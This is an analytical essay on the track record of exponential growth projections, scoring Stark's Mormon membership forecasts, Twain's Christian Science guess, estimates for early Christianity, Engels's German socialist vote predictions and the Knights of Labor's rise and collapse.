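# The track record of exponential growth projections for social movements and technologies

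## What an exponential projection claims and how to score it

An exponential growth projection assumes that if a quantity has grown by a roughly constant percentage over some period, it will keep growing at that rate, often for decades. People have made such projections for churches, political parties, machines and machine prices. In a well-known example from 1984, which he recounts in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, the American sociologist Rodney Stark projected the membership of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the Mormon church, in 2080. It would be about 64 million if the church grew by 30% a decade from 1980, and about 267 million if it grew by 50%.

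Projections can also err by being too cautious. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) found that most models of the energy economy had underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. To compare errors of both kinds across subjects as different as religion and solar panels, we need to state exactly what each projection claimed and score them all the same way.

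### Constant percentages

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. If a quantity starts at N₀ and grows at a rate r per year, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + r)^t

A quantity growing at a constant rate r per year has a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. This depends only on the rate, so a movement growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years whether it has a thousand members or a million.

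| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 6.7 | 17 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 | 190 | 2,620 |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 29 | 837 | 24,200 |

A few noisy years of data can easily leave a forecaster unsure whether the true growth rate is 30% or 40% a year. Projections at those two rates differ by a factor of 2.1 after ten years and a factor of 9 after thirty. Stark's two figures differ fourfold for the same reason, since their growth rates are twenty percentage points per decade apart and compound over ten decades.

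A constant percentage growth rate is a stronger claim than it looks, because the number added each decade has to keep growing too. At Stark's higher rate, a church of about 4.6 million in 1980 would gain 2.3 million members in the 1980s and 89 million in the 2070s. Whatever brings in new members would have to bring in nearly forty times as many in the last decade as in the first.

Analysts usually draw such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a faster rate. A change in the growth rate bends the line, which is much easier to see than a change in the steepness of an upward curve. But the logarithmic scale also makes large errors look small. On a chart spanning six powers of ten, a projection that is double the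 true value sits only a twentieth of the chart's height above it.

An S-curve can pass for exponential growth in its early stages, but it then slows and levels off at a ceiling. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, divides the curve into slow growth, rapid growth and saturation, and notes that a decline sometimes follows when something better comes along. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve starts as a nearly straight line and then bends towards the horizontal. The height of the ceiling is hard to estimate until the bend is well under way.

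In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Suppose a quantity takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, so the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. No real quantity can become infinite, so the pattern has to break before that date.

### What people project

Most of these projections concern either a movement's number of adherents or a technology's cost, technical performance, or number of units in use.

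The number of adherents or units in use has a ceiling. A church cannot have more members than there are people, and a market can absorb only so many cars. The ceiling may rise as populations grow and households buy second cars, but much more slowly than anything growing at 40% a year. Way and colleagues find that production of successful technologies grows exponentially, often for many decades, before growth slows as the market saturates.

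Knowing that growth has a ceiling only helps a little in predicting when it will stop. A movement with 10,000 members in a country of 50 million can double twelve times before it runs out of people, which takes about 25 years at 40% annual growth. The practical ceiling is the number of people who would ever join, which is usually lower than the population, and nobody knows it in advance.

Population size does not limit how far performance can improve or costs can fall. Physical limits exist, but they may be many doublings away, and engineers can sometimes switch to a design that the old limit does not constrain. A cost that falls by a constant percentage never reaches zero. If a cost keeps falling by 10% a year, roughly the pace that Way and colleagues report for solar panels, wind power and batteries, it halves every six and a half years. Energy modellers often assume a "floor cost" below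 which a technology can never go. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors, and the cost of solar power has repeatedly fallen below the ones that modellers assumed.

Solar power is a favourable case, though. By the same account, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, while nuclear power has become more expensive. So the lack of an obvious ceiling is a poor reason to expect exponential improvement.

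Cost declines can also slow because deployment slows. Under the experience curve, or Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. While production grows exponentially, those doublings come at regular intervals, so cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Once the market fills up, each doubling takes longer and the yearly percentage fall in cost shrinks, even if the relation between production and cost has not changed.

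### The score

Scoring a projection requires a record of who projected what, from which data and to which date. The score is the projected value divided by the actual value at that date. A ratio of 4 means the projection was four times too high, and a ratio of 0.25 means four times too low. For costs, a ratio above 1 means the forecaster expected too little progress rather than too much.

Percentage error, the more familiar measure, penalises projections that are too high more than those that are too low. If the actual value is 100, a projection of 400 has an error of 300%, while a projection of 25, wrong by the same factor, has an error of only 75%. A projection that is too low but still positive always has an error below 100%. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, points out that choosing between methods by their average percentage error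 therefore favours those that predict too low, and that using the logarithm of the ratio of prediction to actual value avoids this bias.

The ratio of a projected figure to the actual one means little without its time span. A projection that is double the actual figure after ten years had an annual growth factor about 7% too high, compared with 1.4% if the same overshoot took fifty years. The starting level also matters when growth is slow. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2019), a study for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, lists a 1980 forecast that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, which gives a ratio of 1.04. Comparing only the increases since 1975 gives a ratio of about 1.13. The two ratios are nearly the same for anything that grows tenfold or more.

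The score should also include the date when growth fell below the projected rate and stayed there, because the level can remain above the projection long after growth has slowed. If a quantity is projected to grow by 40% a year but grows by 60% a year for three years and 20% a year after that, it will still be above the projection at the end of the fifth year, even though it has grown at half the projected rate for two years. An advocate who compared only the levels would report that growth was ahead of the projection.

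Exponential projections are easier to check than most statements about the future. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, chose population as his subject partly because anyone can compare a forecast number with a later census, whereas it is hard even to identify which of Marx's or Weber's statements count as forecasts. But numerical forecasts can also be hard to check. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast of 232 million Americans aged 14 and older by 2000; the two available sources disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15. Membership rolls and counts of "users" can be worse, since whoever keeps the count can change the definition.

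### Projections, forecasts and the people who make them

"If this rate continues, there will be 267 million" is a conditional projection, whereas "There will be 267 million" is a forecast. Joop de Beer (2000), in *Dealing with uncertainty in population forecasting*, a paper from the Dutch statistical office, distinguishes the two by their assumptions. The result is a forecast if the author considers the assumptions the most probable course of events, and only a projection if they are arbitrary or describe a goal. Wagenvoort is stricter and reserves "forecast" for statements that attach probabilities to outcomes. Few well-known exponential projections would meet that definition, so de Beer's is more useful for judging them.

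Official bodies rely heavily on the distinction between projections and forecasts. The International Energy Agency, which publishes widely used energy outlooks, states in its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) that none of its individual scenarios should be regarded as a forecast. Keyfitz criticised this defence in demography. He wrote that demographers at official agencies protect themselves by calling their work projections, which leaves the responsibility with the user, but often fail to state the assumptions on which the numbers supposedly depend. He added that everyone uses the numbers as forecasts anyway, and he therefore scored them as forecasts. De Beer agrees that users need forecasts, and adds that an error is not necessarily a mistake, because a forecaster who used the available information properly can still be wrong, and one who gets the number exactly right was lucky.

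A conditional projection should be scored with a ratio like any other, because people remember and act on the number. But a claim about what will happen "if this rate continues" remains true when the rate does not continue. A bad ratio therefore counts against the trend, but it counts against the author only if the author also claimed that the rate would continue.

Stark did some of each. He called his figures an exercise in "the arithmetic of the possible", and both of his growth rates were below the church's average of 61% a decade over the previous thirty years. He also checked the figures against membership up to 2003 and reported that membership was ahead of his most optimistic projection. According to Deseret News' *LDS Church growing at warp speed, sociologist says*, he told an audience of Mormon historians that the 267 million might be too low. Deseret News' *14 million Mormons and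 counting* quotes his later wish that he had simply predicted "a large religious group".

Stark was not a Mormon, which makes him a sympathetic analyst trying to be right about the church's growth, rather than an advocate who wants it to happen and may quote the projection to help it along. This distinction affects how far to trust the choice of starting year and growth rate, but it is a matter of degree. Stark had presented Mormonism as a rare chance to watch a new world religion arise, so his research programme would become more important if the church kept growing. Some church members enthusiastically took up his projection.

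### Which cases people remember

Muehlhauser observed that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing embarrassing failures. Exponential projections are easy to cherry-pick in the same way, because a wildly wrong projection or a trend that held for fifty years makes a better story than a projection that came out 40% too high and was then forgotten.

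The subjects of the projections are also a biased sample. Stark noted that almost all new religious movements stay obscure, so scholars who study how religions rise have to study the exceptions. A collection of successful movements will make sustained growth look normal. Other selection rules bias the sample the opposite way, toward growth that levels off. Wagenvoort began with 1,362 historical growth series and kept 120, dropping duplicates, short series, and any series that had not yet come more than 80% of the way to its estimated ceiling. Because of that last rule, every curve in the final set levels off, so the set can show what levelling off looks like but not how often or how soon it happens.

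Case histories are still the best source on why growth departs from an exponential path. They can show when it did so, what changed at that moment and what the projector could have known. But they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many cases have been forgotten for each one remembered.

An audit collects many old forecasts and counts how many came true, which in principle gives a success rate. Muehlhauser looked for audits of forecasts made at least ten years ahead but learned little. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. For example, whether "reliable weather forecasts" existed by 1988 depends entirely on what counts as reliable. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and they often had weak incentives to be accurate. There was usually no simple baseline for comparison, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy.

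Back-tests avoid several of these problems by generating forecasts mechanically. The analyst picks a past date, fits a trend using only the data available then, extends it, and compares the result with what followed, keeping every forecast whether or not it was accurate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied this method to cost data for 53 technologies and derived a formula for how the spread of forecast errors grows with the forecast horizon. Way and colleagues report that the errors in roughly 6,000 such forecasts, covering 50 technologies and up to 20 years ahead, closely matched the formula's predictions.

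The 6,000 forecasts are far more evidence than any list of anecdotes, but they amount to fewer than 6,000 independent trials because each technology contributes about 120 overlapping forecasts. The sample is also limited to technologies whose costs somebody thought worth recording for years. A back-test may also use information that was unavailable at the forecast date. When Way and colleagues tested their method on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), they used the real production figures from after each forecast date. Their test shows how well production predicts cost, but a forecaster working at the time would have had to predict production as well.

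## Religious movements: Mormonism, Christian Science and early Christianity

Stark's projection for the Mormon church covers 100 years, of which 45 have passed. It started from 4,639,822 members at the end of 1980. He projected 64 million members if the church grew by 30% per decade, a 13.8-fold increase, and 267 million if it grew by 50% per decade, a 57.7-fold increase.

Stark called the 30% path conservative, and it was well below the church's post-war growth, but it looks less cautious over a longer period. A table in Stark (1998), in *The Basis of Mormon Success*, shows membership rising from 283,765 in 1900 to 1,111,314 in 1950, an average of 31% a decade. His conservative path therefore assumed that the church would grow for another hundred years at about the rate it had averaged in the first half of the twentieth century.

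### The score after 45 years

The table sets both paths beside official year-end membership, in millions.

| Year | 30% path | 50% path | Actual | 30% path ÷ actual | 50% path ÷ actual | Actual growth over previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 67% |
| 2000 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 43% |
| 2010 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 14.1 | 0.72 | 1.11 | 28% |
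| 2020 | 13.3 | 23.5 | 16.7 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 18% |
| 2025 | 15.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 | 0.84 | 1.61 | 14% |

Stark (1996), in *So Far, So Good*, checked the first 15 years and found that membership in 1995 exceeded his highest projection, which assumed growth of 50% per decade, by almost a million. But membership was already 800,000 above that projection in 1990, and half a million of that lead came from two exceptional years, 1989 and 1990. The projection requires growth of 4.1% a year, which the church last achieved in 1991, so growth had been below the projected rate for four years when Stark published his check.

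Membership stayed above the 50% path until 2003, the last year in Stark's later check. It matched the path in 2004 and was clearly below it by 2005. In a 2010 Patheos interview, *Not a Time of Slumping Religion*, Stark said he did not know whether the church was still growing as fast as before. He assumed it was still growing because its members still worked hard at it.

The 30% path requires membership to grow 2.7% a year. Annual growth fell below that rate in 2003 and has stayed there, but The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) reported 17,887,212 members at the end of 2025, still about 2.8 million more than the path. The surplus comes from faster growth in the 1980s and 1990s, and it is shrinking. If membership keeps growing at its average rate for 2015–2025, it will fall below the path around 2038 and reach about 37.5 million in 2080. If it grows at the faster 2025 rate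 of 2.2%, it will fall below the path around 2059 and reach 58 million in 2080. Reaching 267 million by 2080 would now require growth of 5% a year.

### A later forecast that did worse

In 1996, Bennion and Young, in *The Uncertain Dynamics of LDS Expansion, 1950-2020*, made several projections of church membership in 2020. They got 121 million by extending each world region's growth rate from the 1980s, and 36.4 million by extending the churchwide rate for that decade, 67%.

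The two totals differ so much because a sum of exponentials with different growth rates is not exponential. The fastest-growing region makes up more of the total each decade, which pulls the overall growth rate up towards its own. Latin American membership had grown by 235% in the 1980s, and three more such decades would have taken it from 2.2 million to 83.6 million, over two-thirds of the church's projected membership. Bennion and Young wrote that regional rates above 100% a decade usually reflect a small starting base and cannot last for more than a few decades. They trusted the churchwide figure more and expected "no more than about 35 million" members in 2020. The church had published the same number, assuming that growth would continue at the past decade's rate.

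The church had 16.7 million members in 2020, so the regional projection was 7.3 times too high and the projection of 35 million was 2.1 times too high. Bennion and Young had noted that growth had roughly halved since 1990 everywhere except Africa, and asked whether this was a brief aberration or a new trend. But they applied the lower rates region by region, and the same compounding problem brought the total back up to 36 million. Extending the churchwide rate for 1990–1994 would have given about 24 million, still 1.4 times too high.

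Both of Stark's projections for 2020 were closer than Bennion and Young's, even though his data were fourteen years older, because he chose rates below the church's recent growth. They started from the church's fastest decade of growth since the 1960s and did not lower that rate enough.

Extrapolation could also have produced an estimate that was too low. Membership grew 2.1-fold between 1920 and 1950, a period that included the Depression and the Second World War. Projecting the same growth over the next thirty years would have given 2.3 million members for 1980, about half the actual number. Projecting the growth from 1960 to 1990 forward another thirty years gives 35.6 million for 2020, more than double the actual number.

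### Births, converts and missionaries

In *The End of Growth* (2022), David Stewart argues that these projections failed because they assumed constant rates of fertility, conversion and retention, all of which fell. Stewart is a lifelong church member who has gathered data on the church's growth for nearly thirty years.

The LDS Church adds members' children to its rolls soon after birth. In the 1970s it added between 20.6 and 24.1 children a year for every 1,000 members, enough on its own for growth of more than 2% a year before deaths and departures. By 2019 the rate had fallen to 5.69. The church added 91,835 children in 2025, compared with 124,000 in 1982, when it had less than a third as many members. In the Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS Church sees a record rise in converts* (2026), Matt Martinich, an independent researcher who tracks the church's growth, attributes the decline to smaller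 families, divorce, and members who marry late or never.

Fewer births also mean fewer missionaries about twenty years later, since the church recruits most of them from its own young people. Missionary labour is an input trend, meaning growth in a resource that drives another trend. The number of missionaries grew by about 50% in the 1980s, but by only 66% in the 31 years from the start of 1995 (47,331) to the end of 2025 (78,596), while membership nearly doubled. According to Stewart, the average number of converts per missionary also fell, from 7.1–8 a year in the 1980s to 3.4–3.7 a year in 2015–2019.

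The Mormon church's yearly membership gains stopped rising around 1990. Its net gain was 329,000 members in 1991, 316,000 in 2000 and 290,000 in 2014. Over those 24 years the yearly gain averaged 317,000 and showed no upward trend. Growth had become linear rather than exponential, so the percentage growth rate fell as membership increased.

### Retention as a limit on growth

Stewart reports that in the late twentieth century, only about half of American converts and a quarter of those elsewhere were attending church a year after baptism. He puts much of the blame on the missionary programme, which allowed roughly two weeks between first meeting someone and baptising them, and judged missionaries by how many people they baptised rather than how many stayed.

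A convert who leaves within months will not recruit friends or raise children in the church, so that baptism adds nothing to later growth. Poor retention also leaves congregations without leaders. Bennion and Young reported that by 1980, 70% of adult male members in Utah had at some point joined the Melchizedek priesthood, the rank from which the church draws its local leaders, but only 19% in Mexico and 17% in Japan had. They warned that this would eventually limit growth, but did not account for it in their projections. Recruiting can also wear out the members who remain. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Why meteoric LDS Church growth has flamed out*, a Nigerian member recalls bringing eight people to church. None of them stayed a year, and he stopped working with the missionaries.

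The official count does not reflect most of these losses. The church removes people who die, resign or lose their membership through church discipline, but it keeps the records of members it cannot find until they would be 110 years old. Stark considered the membership data "extremely accurate". That may well be true of the data on who joined, but the totals are a poor guide to how many people still belong.

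Stewart cites work by Ronald Lawson and Kenneth Xydias, who compared the church's membership rolls with censuses and surveys in which people state their own religion. The number who identified as Latter-day Saints was about 90% of the number on the rolls in the United States, but only 28% elsewhere. If those ratios still hold, roughly 9 million of the 17.9 million people on the rolls in 2025 would identify as Latter-day Saints. In Canada, the number identifying with the church fell from 105,365 in the 2011 census to 85,315 in 2021, when the rolls showed nearly 200,000.

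Congregation counts are harder to inflate than membership rolls because somebody has to run each congregation. In Latin America, the rolls grew by 2.8 million over the two decades to 2019, while the number of congregations fell by 109. Worldwide, the church had 13,213 congregations in 1981 and 32,046 in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase. Stark's lower projection of 30% growth a decade would have meant a 3.2-fold increase. The church has therefore beaten that projection in names on the rolls but not in congregations.

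### Witnesses and Adventists

Stark expected secularisation to help the church, because people in secular societies would look for something to replace the older faiths. Stewart's evidence suggests otherwise. In his analysis of growth between 1997 and 2017, a country's level of human development, an index of income, education and health, was the strongest single correlate of slow Mormon growth. Religion Watch's *LDS stagnation* (2019) describes a study of 20 Latin American countries by the anthropologist Henri Gooren, in which slow growth went with higher development in 16. The exceptions included prosperous Panama and Costa Rica, where the church grew, and Haiti, where it barely grew.

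Stewart doubts that outside conditions explain the whole slowdown, because Jehovah's Witnesses and Seventh-day Adventists grew faster under the same conditions. Like Mormonism, both began in nineteenth-century America and send members out to win converts. Religion Watch reports that between 1981 and 2017 the number of Witness congregations tripled and the number of Adventist churches quadrupled. That is growth of about 36% and 47% a decade, compared with 26% for Mormon congregations. By 2019 the Adventists counted 21.4 million members, of whom 9.5 million attended in an average week. The Witnesses, who count only people who actively preach, had about 8.5 million.

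The Adventists come closest to the kind of growth Stark projected. *The patterns, sources and implications of rapid church growth* (2019) puts their membership at 5,440 in 1870 and their growth in the 1980s at 91%. From 1870 to 2019 they averaged about 74% a decade. An average over 149 years can hide a recent slowdown, but it shows that a church can average more than Stark's higher rate for over a century.

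Stewart credits the rivals' stricter preparation for baptism and their reliance on ordinary local members rather than visiting missionaries. Stephen Cranney, a data scientist who reviewed the study, accepts the overall trends but not this explanation. He told The Salt Lake Tribune that the Witnesses differ from the Latter-day Saints in so many ways that one cannot tell from their faster growth alone which practice to copy. Books & Culture's *Saints Rising* (2006) compared Mormons and Witnesses on the ten criteria in Stark's own theory of religious success. It rated them about even on six and put the Mormons ahead on three and the Witnesses on one, but the Witnesses had slightly more adherents in 2000 on the estimates it used. Stark's theory fits both churches about equally well, so it gives little reason to expect that Mormonism in particular would keep growing exponentially.

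### The recent rise in convert baptisms

Latter-day Saint convert baptisms have risen sharply since the pandemic. Deseret News' *Latter-day Saint growth tops 66% since 2000* (2026) reports 248,835 in 2019, 125,930 in 2020, 168,283 in 2021 and 385,490 in 2025. The 2025 total is 55% above 2019 and 17% above the previous record, set in 1990. Total membership grew 2.2% in 2025, the fastest rate since 2012.

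This counts against Stewart, who wrote in 2022 that he saw no major development likely to reverse the slowdown, apart from modest prospects in Africa. He also expected the number of congregations to grow by around 1% a year or less, and it grew by 1.2% in 2025. One year is not enough to refute a forecast for several decades, but conversions began their steepest rise in decades just as *The End of Growth?* appeared.

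The rise does not put the church back on either of Stark's paths. Converts in 1990 equalled 4.5% of the membership at the start of that year, compared with 2.2% in 2025. To match the 1990 rate, the church would have needed about 793,000 converts in 2025. To grow at the rate of the 30% path, it would need a net gain of roughly 476,000 members in 2026, about 100,000 more than in 2025.

It is also too early to know how many new converts will stay. Martinich attributes the surge to greater interest in religion rather than to any major change in how missionaries work, so the old retention problem may well persist. Convert baptisms have grown by 19% to 26% a year since 2022. Another decade of 25% growth would bring 3.6 million converts a year, but that projection would rest on even less data than Stark's did.

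### Mark Twain on Christian Science

The American novelist Mark Twain made a far worse projection about Christian Science, a movement he disliked. Founded by Mary Baker Eddy, it teaches that prayer can heal illness. According to the Mary Baker Eddy Papers' *Mark Twain*, Twain accepted that it could sometimes heal people but attacked Eddy and her church in magazine articles in 1902 and 1903. Twain's *Christian Science* (1907) reprinted the articles with new material. He guessed that America would have ten million Christian Scientists by 1920 and thirty million by 1930, and thought they would be governing the country by 1940.

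The forecast predates the book. The publisher first set the text in type in 1903, according to Mark Twain Project's *Explanatory Notes*, so Twain was looking about 17 years ahead to his first date. The US government's census of religious bodies counted fewer than 100,000 Christian Scientists in 1906, about 202,000 in 1926 and about 269,000 in 1936. Twain's figure for 1920 was about 50 times too high even against the 1926 count, and his figure for 1930 was more than 110 times too high even against the 1936 count. Growing from under 100,000 in 1906 to ten million in 1920 would have required a rate of at least 39% a year.

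Twain was right that Christian Science was growing. Its membership rose by about a third between 1926 and 1936, slightly more than Stark's lower rate. But he wrongly expected a small movement's early pace to continue until it had won over a large part of the country. Wishful thinking cannot explain the error, because he did not want the church to succeed. Opponents who see a movement as a threat also have reason to take its growth seriously and to assume that nothing will stop it.

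### Early Christianity

Stark also used compound growth to explain how Christianity spread through the Roman Empire. In the talk to Mormon historians that Deseret News covered, he argued that steady growth would have been enough to produce millions of Christians by the year 300, without the mass conversions that many historians had thought necessary. If there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and their number grew by 40% a decade, there would be 1,000 × 1.4²⁶, or about 6.3 million, by 300. That is 3.4% a year, with a doubling time of 21 years. Since the Mormons had grown faster than that, he saw no need to explain Christianity's growth by miracles.

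If the reconstruction is right, Christianity grew exponentially for 260 years, far longer than Stark's Mormon projection has lasted so far. But his calculation cannot show that growth was steady, because he only solved for the average rate that connects a starting number to an ending number. Such an average can hide large variation. Recorded Mormon membership also grew by an average of 40% a decade between 1850 and 2025, but growth in individual decades ranged from 18% to 73%, and over the last ten years it was 14%.

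Both of Stark's endpoints are also guesses, since nobody counted Christians across the empire. The Book of Acts describes about 5,000 believers in Jerusalem soon after the crucifixion, many more than Stark assumed for the year 40. In *The Triumph of Christianity* (2018), the historian Bart Ehrman estimates about 20 followers just after the crucifixion and roughly three million Christians in 300, both lower than Stark's figures. He thinks growth was very fast at first and slowed later.

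These disagreements don't change the average growth rate much, because their effect is spread over 26 decades of compounding. Starting from 5,000 believers in the year 40 lowers the rate from 40% to about 31% a decade, and also halving the final number lowers it to about 28%. So Christianity could still have reached several million people without mass conversions, which is Stark's main point. The claim that it grew at a constant rate is much weaker, and it is false if Ehrman's figures are right.

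However Christianity grew before 300, it could not have kept growing at 40% a decade for long afterward. At that rate, there would have been 34 million Christians by 350 and 66 million by 370, more than the whole Roman Empire's population, which historians usually put at roughly 60 million.

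## Political and ethical movements: socialist votes, labour unions and meat replacement

In his *Introduction to Karl Marx’s The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850* (1895), Friedrich Engels, who wrote the *Communist Manifesto* with Marx, likened Germany's Social Democrats to the early Christians, a "party of overthrow" that kept spreading despite the authorities. He wrote that the socialist vote was rising as steadily and irresistibly as "a natural process". He predicted that if this continued, the party would win over most of the lower middle class and small farmers by the end of the century and become the decisive power in Germany.

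In *Socialism in Germany*, written in October 1891, Engels listed the party's past votes and concluded that the date of its victory could be worked out "almost by mathematical calculation". He expected at least 2.5 million votes in 1895, 3.5 to 4 million by 1900, and victory in about ten years. In a letter from the same month, he called this an "almost absolute certainty" (Marxists Internet Archive, *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1891*). In 1893 he told a London newspaper that the party would have a majority between 1900 and 1910 if it kept growing at its "normal rate" (*Interview of Frederick Engels by the Daily Chronicle Correspondent*).

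These were forecasts despite the "if", because Engels clearly believed the growth would continue. He said that a European war or a bloody clash with the army could interrupt it, but neither happened before 1914, so neither explains why the forecasts failed.

### The German socialist vote, 1871–1912

Men aged 25 and over elected the Reichstag, the German parliament. The table uses the official results in German History in Documents and Images' *Election Results in Overview*. Yearly growth rates are based on the number of whole calendar years between elections.

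| Election | Socialist votes (thousands) | Share of votes | Share of seats | Change in votes since last election | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 124 | 3.2% | 0.5% | – | – |
| 1874 | 352 | 6.8% | 2.3% | +184% | 42% |
| 1877 | 493 | 9.1% | 3.0% | +40% | 12% |
| 1878 | 437 | 7.6% | 2.3% | −11% | −11% |
| 1881 | 312 | 6.1% | 3.0% | −29% | −11% |
| 1884 | 550 | 9.7% | 6.0% | +76% | 21% |
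| 1887 | 763 | 10.1% | 2.8% | +39% | 12% |
| 1890 | 1,427 | 19.7% | 8.8% | +87% | 23% |
| 1893 | 1,787 | 23.3% | 11.1% | +25% | 8% |
| 1898 | 2,107 | 27.2% | 14.1% | +18% | 3% |
| 1903 | 3,011 | 31.7% | 20.4% | +43% | 7% |
| 1907 | 3,259 | 29.0% | 10.8% | +8% | 2% |
| 1912 | 4,250 | 34.8% | 27.7% | +30% | 5% |

The socialist vote's rapid growth ended in 1890, the year before Engels made his calculation. The vote grew by an average of 13.7% a year between 1871 and 1890, doubling about every five and a half years, but by 5.1% a year between 1890 and 1912, when doubling took 14 years. The party gained about 221,000 votes a year between 1887 and 1890, and did not gain votes that quickly again before the war.

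Even the slower growth after 1890 overstates the party's gain in support, because about half of the compound growth in its vote came from more people voting. Between 1890 and 1912, the number of men entitled to vote rose from 10.1 million to 14.4 million, and turnout rose from 71% to 85%. The socialist vote tripled over that period, but the party's share of the vote grew only 1.8-fold.

Germany held no national election in 1895 or 1900, so Engels's figures for those years can only be compared with estimates. If the party's vote grew at a constant rate between the elections before and after each date, it would have been about 1.9 million in 1895 and 2.4 million in 1900. Engels's figure for 1895 was about 1.3 times the estimate, and his range for 1900 was 1.4 to 1.6 times the estimate. The party did not pass 3.5 million votes until 1912.

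His projection of the party's share of the electorate was less accurate. He divided his projected 3.5 to 4 million votes by ten million registered voters, roughly the number in 1890, as if the electorate would not grow. This gave 35–40% of registered voters in 1900. The party won the votes of 18% of registered voters in 1898 and only 29% in 1912.

Engels's vote forecasts were fairly cautious compared with simple extrapolation. They required growth of 9% to 12% a year from 1890, but the figures he listed had grown by about 15% a year since 1871. His 1871 figure of 102,000 votes was lower than the corrected official count. Extending the official growth rate for 1871–1890 would have given 5.2 million votes in 1900 and 24 million in 1912, about 10 million more than the number of men entitled to vote that year.

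The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting year. In 1878 the government banned the party's organisations and newspapers, though socialists could still stand for election, and the party's vote fell. The vote reached its low point in 1881, then grew by 18% a year until 1890. Measured from 1877, before the ban, it grew by only 8.5% a year to 1890, because much of the growth after 1881 was recovery. The list that Engels printed in 1891 left out the elections of 1878 and 1881, the only two in which the vote had fallen, so the rise looked much steadier than it was. Even at 8.5% a year from 1890, the party would have won 8.6 million votes in 1912, twice the actual number.

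By 1881 the socialist vote had fallen at two elections in a row and stood 37% below its 1877 level. An opponent of the party who projected that decline forward would have made a much bigger mistake, predicting about 111,000 votes in 1890, a thirteenth of the actual number.

Engels also overestimated how many voters the party already had. In the 1893 interview he put its latest vote at over 2 million, but the official count was 1.79 million. In 1895 he wrote that the party could already count on 2.25 million votes, more than it won in 1898. In 1891 he had predicted 2.5 million for 1895, and although his new figure was lower, he still expected the party to dominate Germany by 1900.

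### Why the votes did not bring a majority

Engels forecast both the Social Democrats' vote and its political effect. In 1891 he argued that a united party with 2.5 million votes could force any government to capitulate, because its opponents were divided. The Social Democrats won 3 million votes in 1903, but no government capitulated.

The electoral system was part of the reason. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Elections to the German Reichstag 1871–1890*, each constituency had about 100,000 inhabitants in 1871, but the government and the right-wing parties refused to redraw the boundaries as people moved. This hurt the socialists, whose voters lived in the growing cities. Engels complained in the interview that the socialist leader Wilhelm Liebknecht had received 51,000 votes in a Berlin constituency of some 500,000 people, which elected only one member.

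Candidates also needed an absolute majority in their constituency. If nobody had one, the top two went to a run-off, where the other parties could unite against a socialist. In 1907 the Social Democrats gained about 250,000 votes but fell from 81 seats to 43. Even a majority of seats would not have put them in government, because the emperor appointed the chancellor.

None of this explains why the party still had only about a third of the vote in 1912. Engels attributed its growth mainly to Germany's rapid industrialisation, which was creating more workers and, he thought, ruining small shopkeepers and clerks who would then join them. On that view, the pool of potential socialists would keep growing until it included most of the country.

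Later scholars have put more weight on the limited size of the working class. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1985 that socialist parties had to win majorities while representing a minority (quoted in Carleton College's *Adam Przeworski's The Electoral Dilemma of Social Democracy*). A party could appeal only to workers and keep losing, or seek other voters and dilute its appeal as a workers' party. If he is right, the party's early growth among industrial workers was a poor guide to how fast it would grow among other voters.

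Engels was aware of the ceiling and knew that the party needed farmers and the lower middle class, but he assumed that they would come over at about the pace that workers had. Economic change brought them over much more slowly, and religion also divided voters. The Centre Party, which represented Catholics of all classes, won 18.6% of the vote in 1890 and still had 16.4% in 1912. Over the same period, the conservative and liberal parties together lost about 15 percentage points, almost exactly what the Social Democrats gained. National totals cannot show who switched, but they suggest that the Social Democrats gained mostly from these Protestant parties and little from the Centre.

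The Social Democrats did take power in November 1918, after defeat in the First World War brought down the monarchy. Two months later, with women voting for the first time, they won 37.9% of the vote, and the Independent Social Democrats, who had broken away during the war, won 7.6%. Even together, the two parties did not have the majority Engels had expected by 1910.

### The Knights of Labor

The Social Democrats' vote kept rising, though more slowly. The Knights of Labor, the largest American labour organisation of the nineteenth century, grew much faster and then lost nearly all its members. It admitted both skilled and unskilled workers and campaigned for an eight-hour working day. Its leaders do not seem to have left any dated projection of its membership, so there is no forecast to score, but an accurate one would have had to include both the rapid growth and the collapse.

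The Knights of Labor grew from about 28,000 members in 1880 to 100,000 in 1884, or 37% a year. In 1886 they reported 729,677 members, up about 170% a year since 1884. The true number may have been closer to a million, because the head office could not keep up with the new local branches. By 1890 no more than 100,000 members remained.

Extending the growth of 1884–1886 would have given 5.3 million members in 1888 and 39 million in 1890, in a country of 63 million people. Extending the slower growth of 1880–1884 would have given about 680,000 members in 1890, still almost seven times the actual number. Choosing a cautious growth rate protects a forecaster against a slowdown, as it did for a while with Stark's Mormon projections, but it doesn't help much if the organisation collapses.

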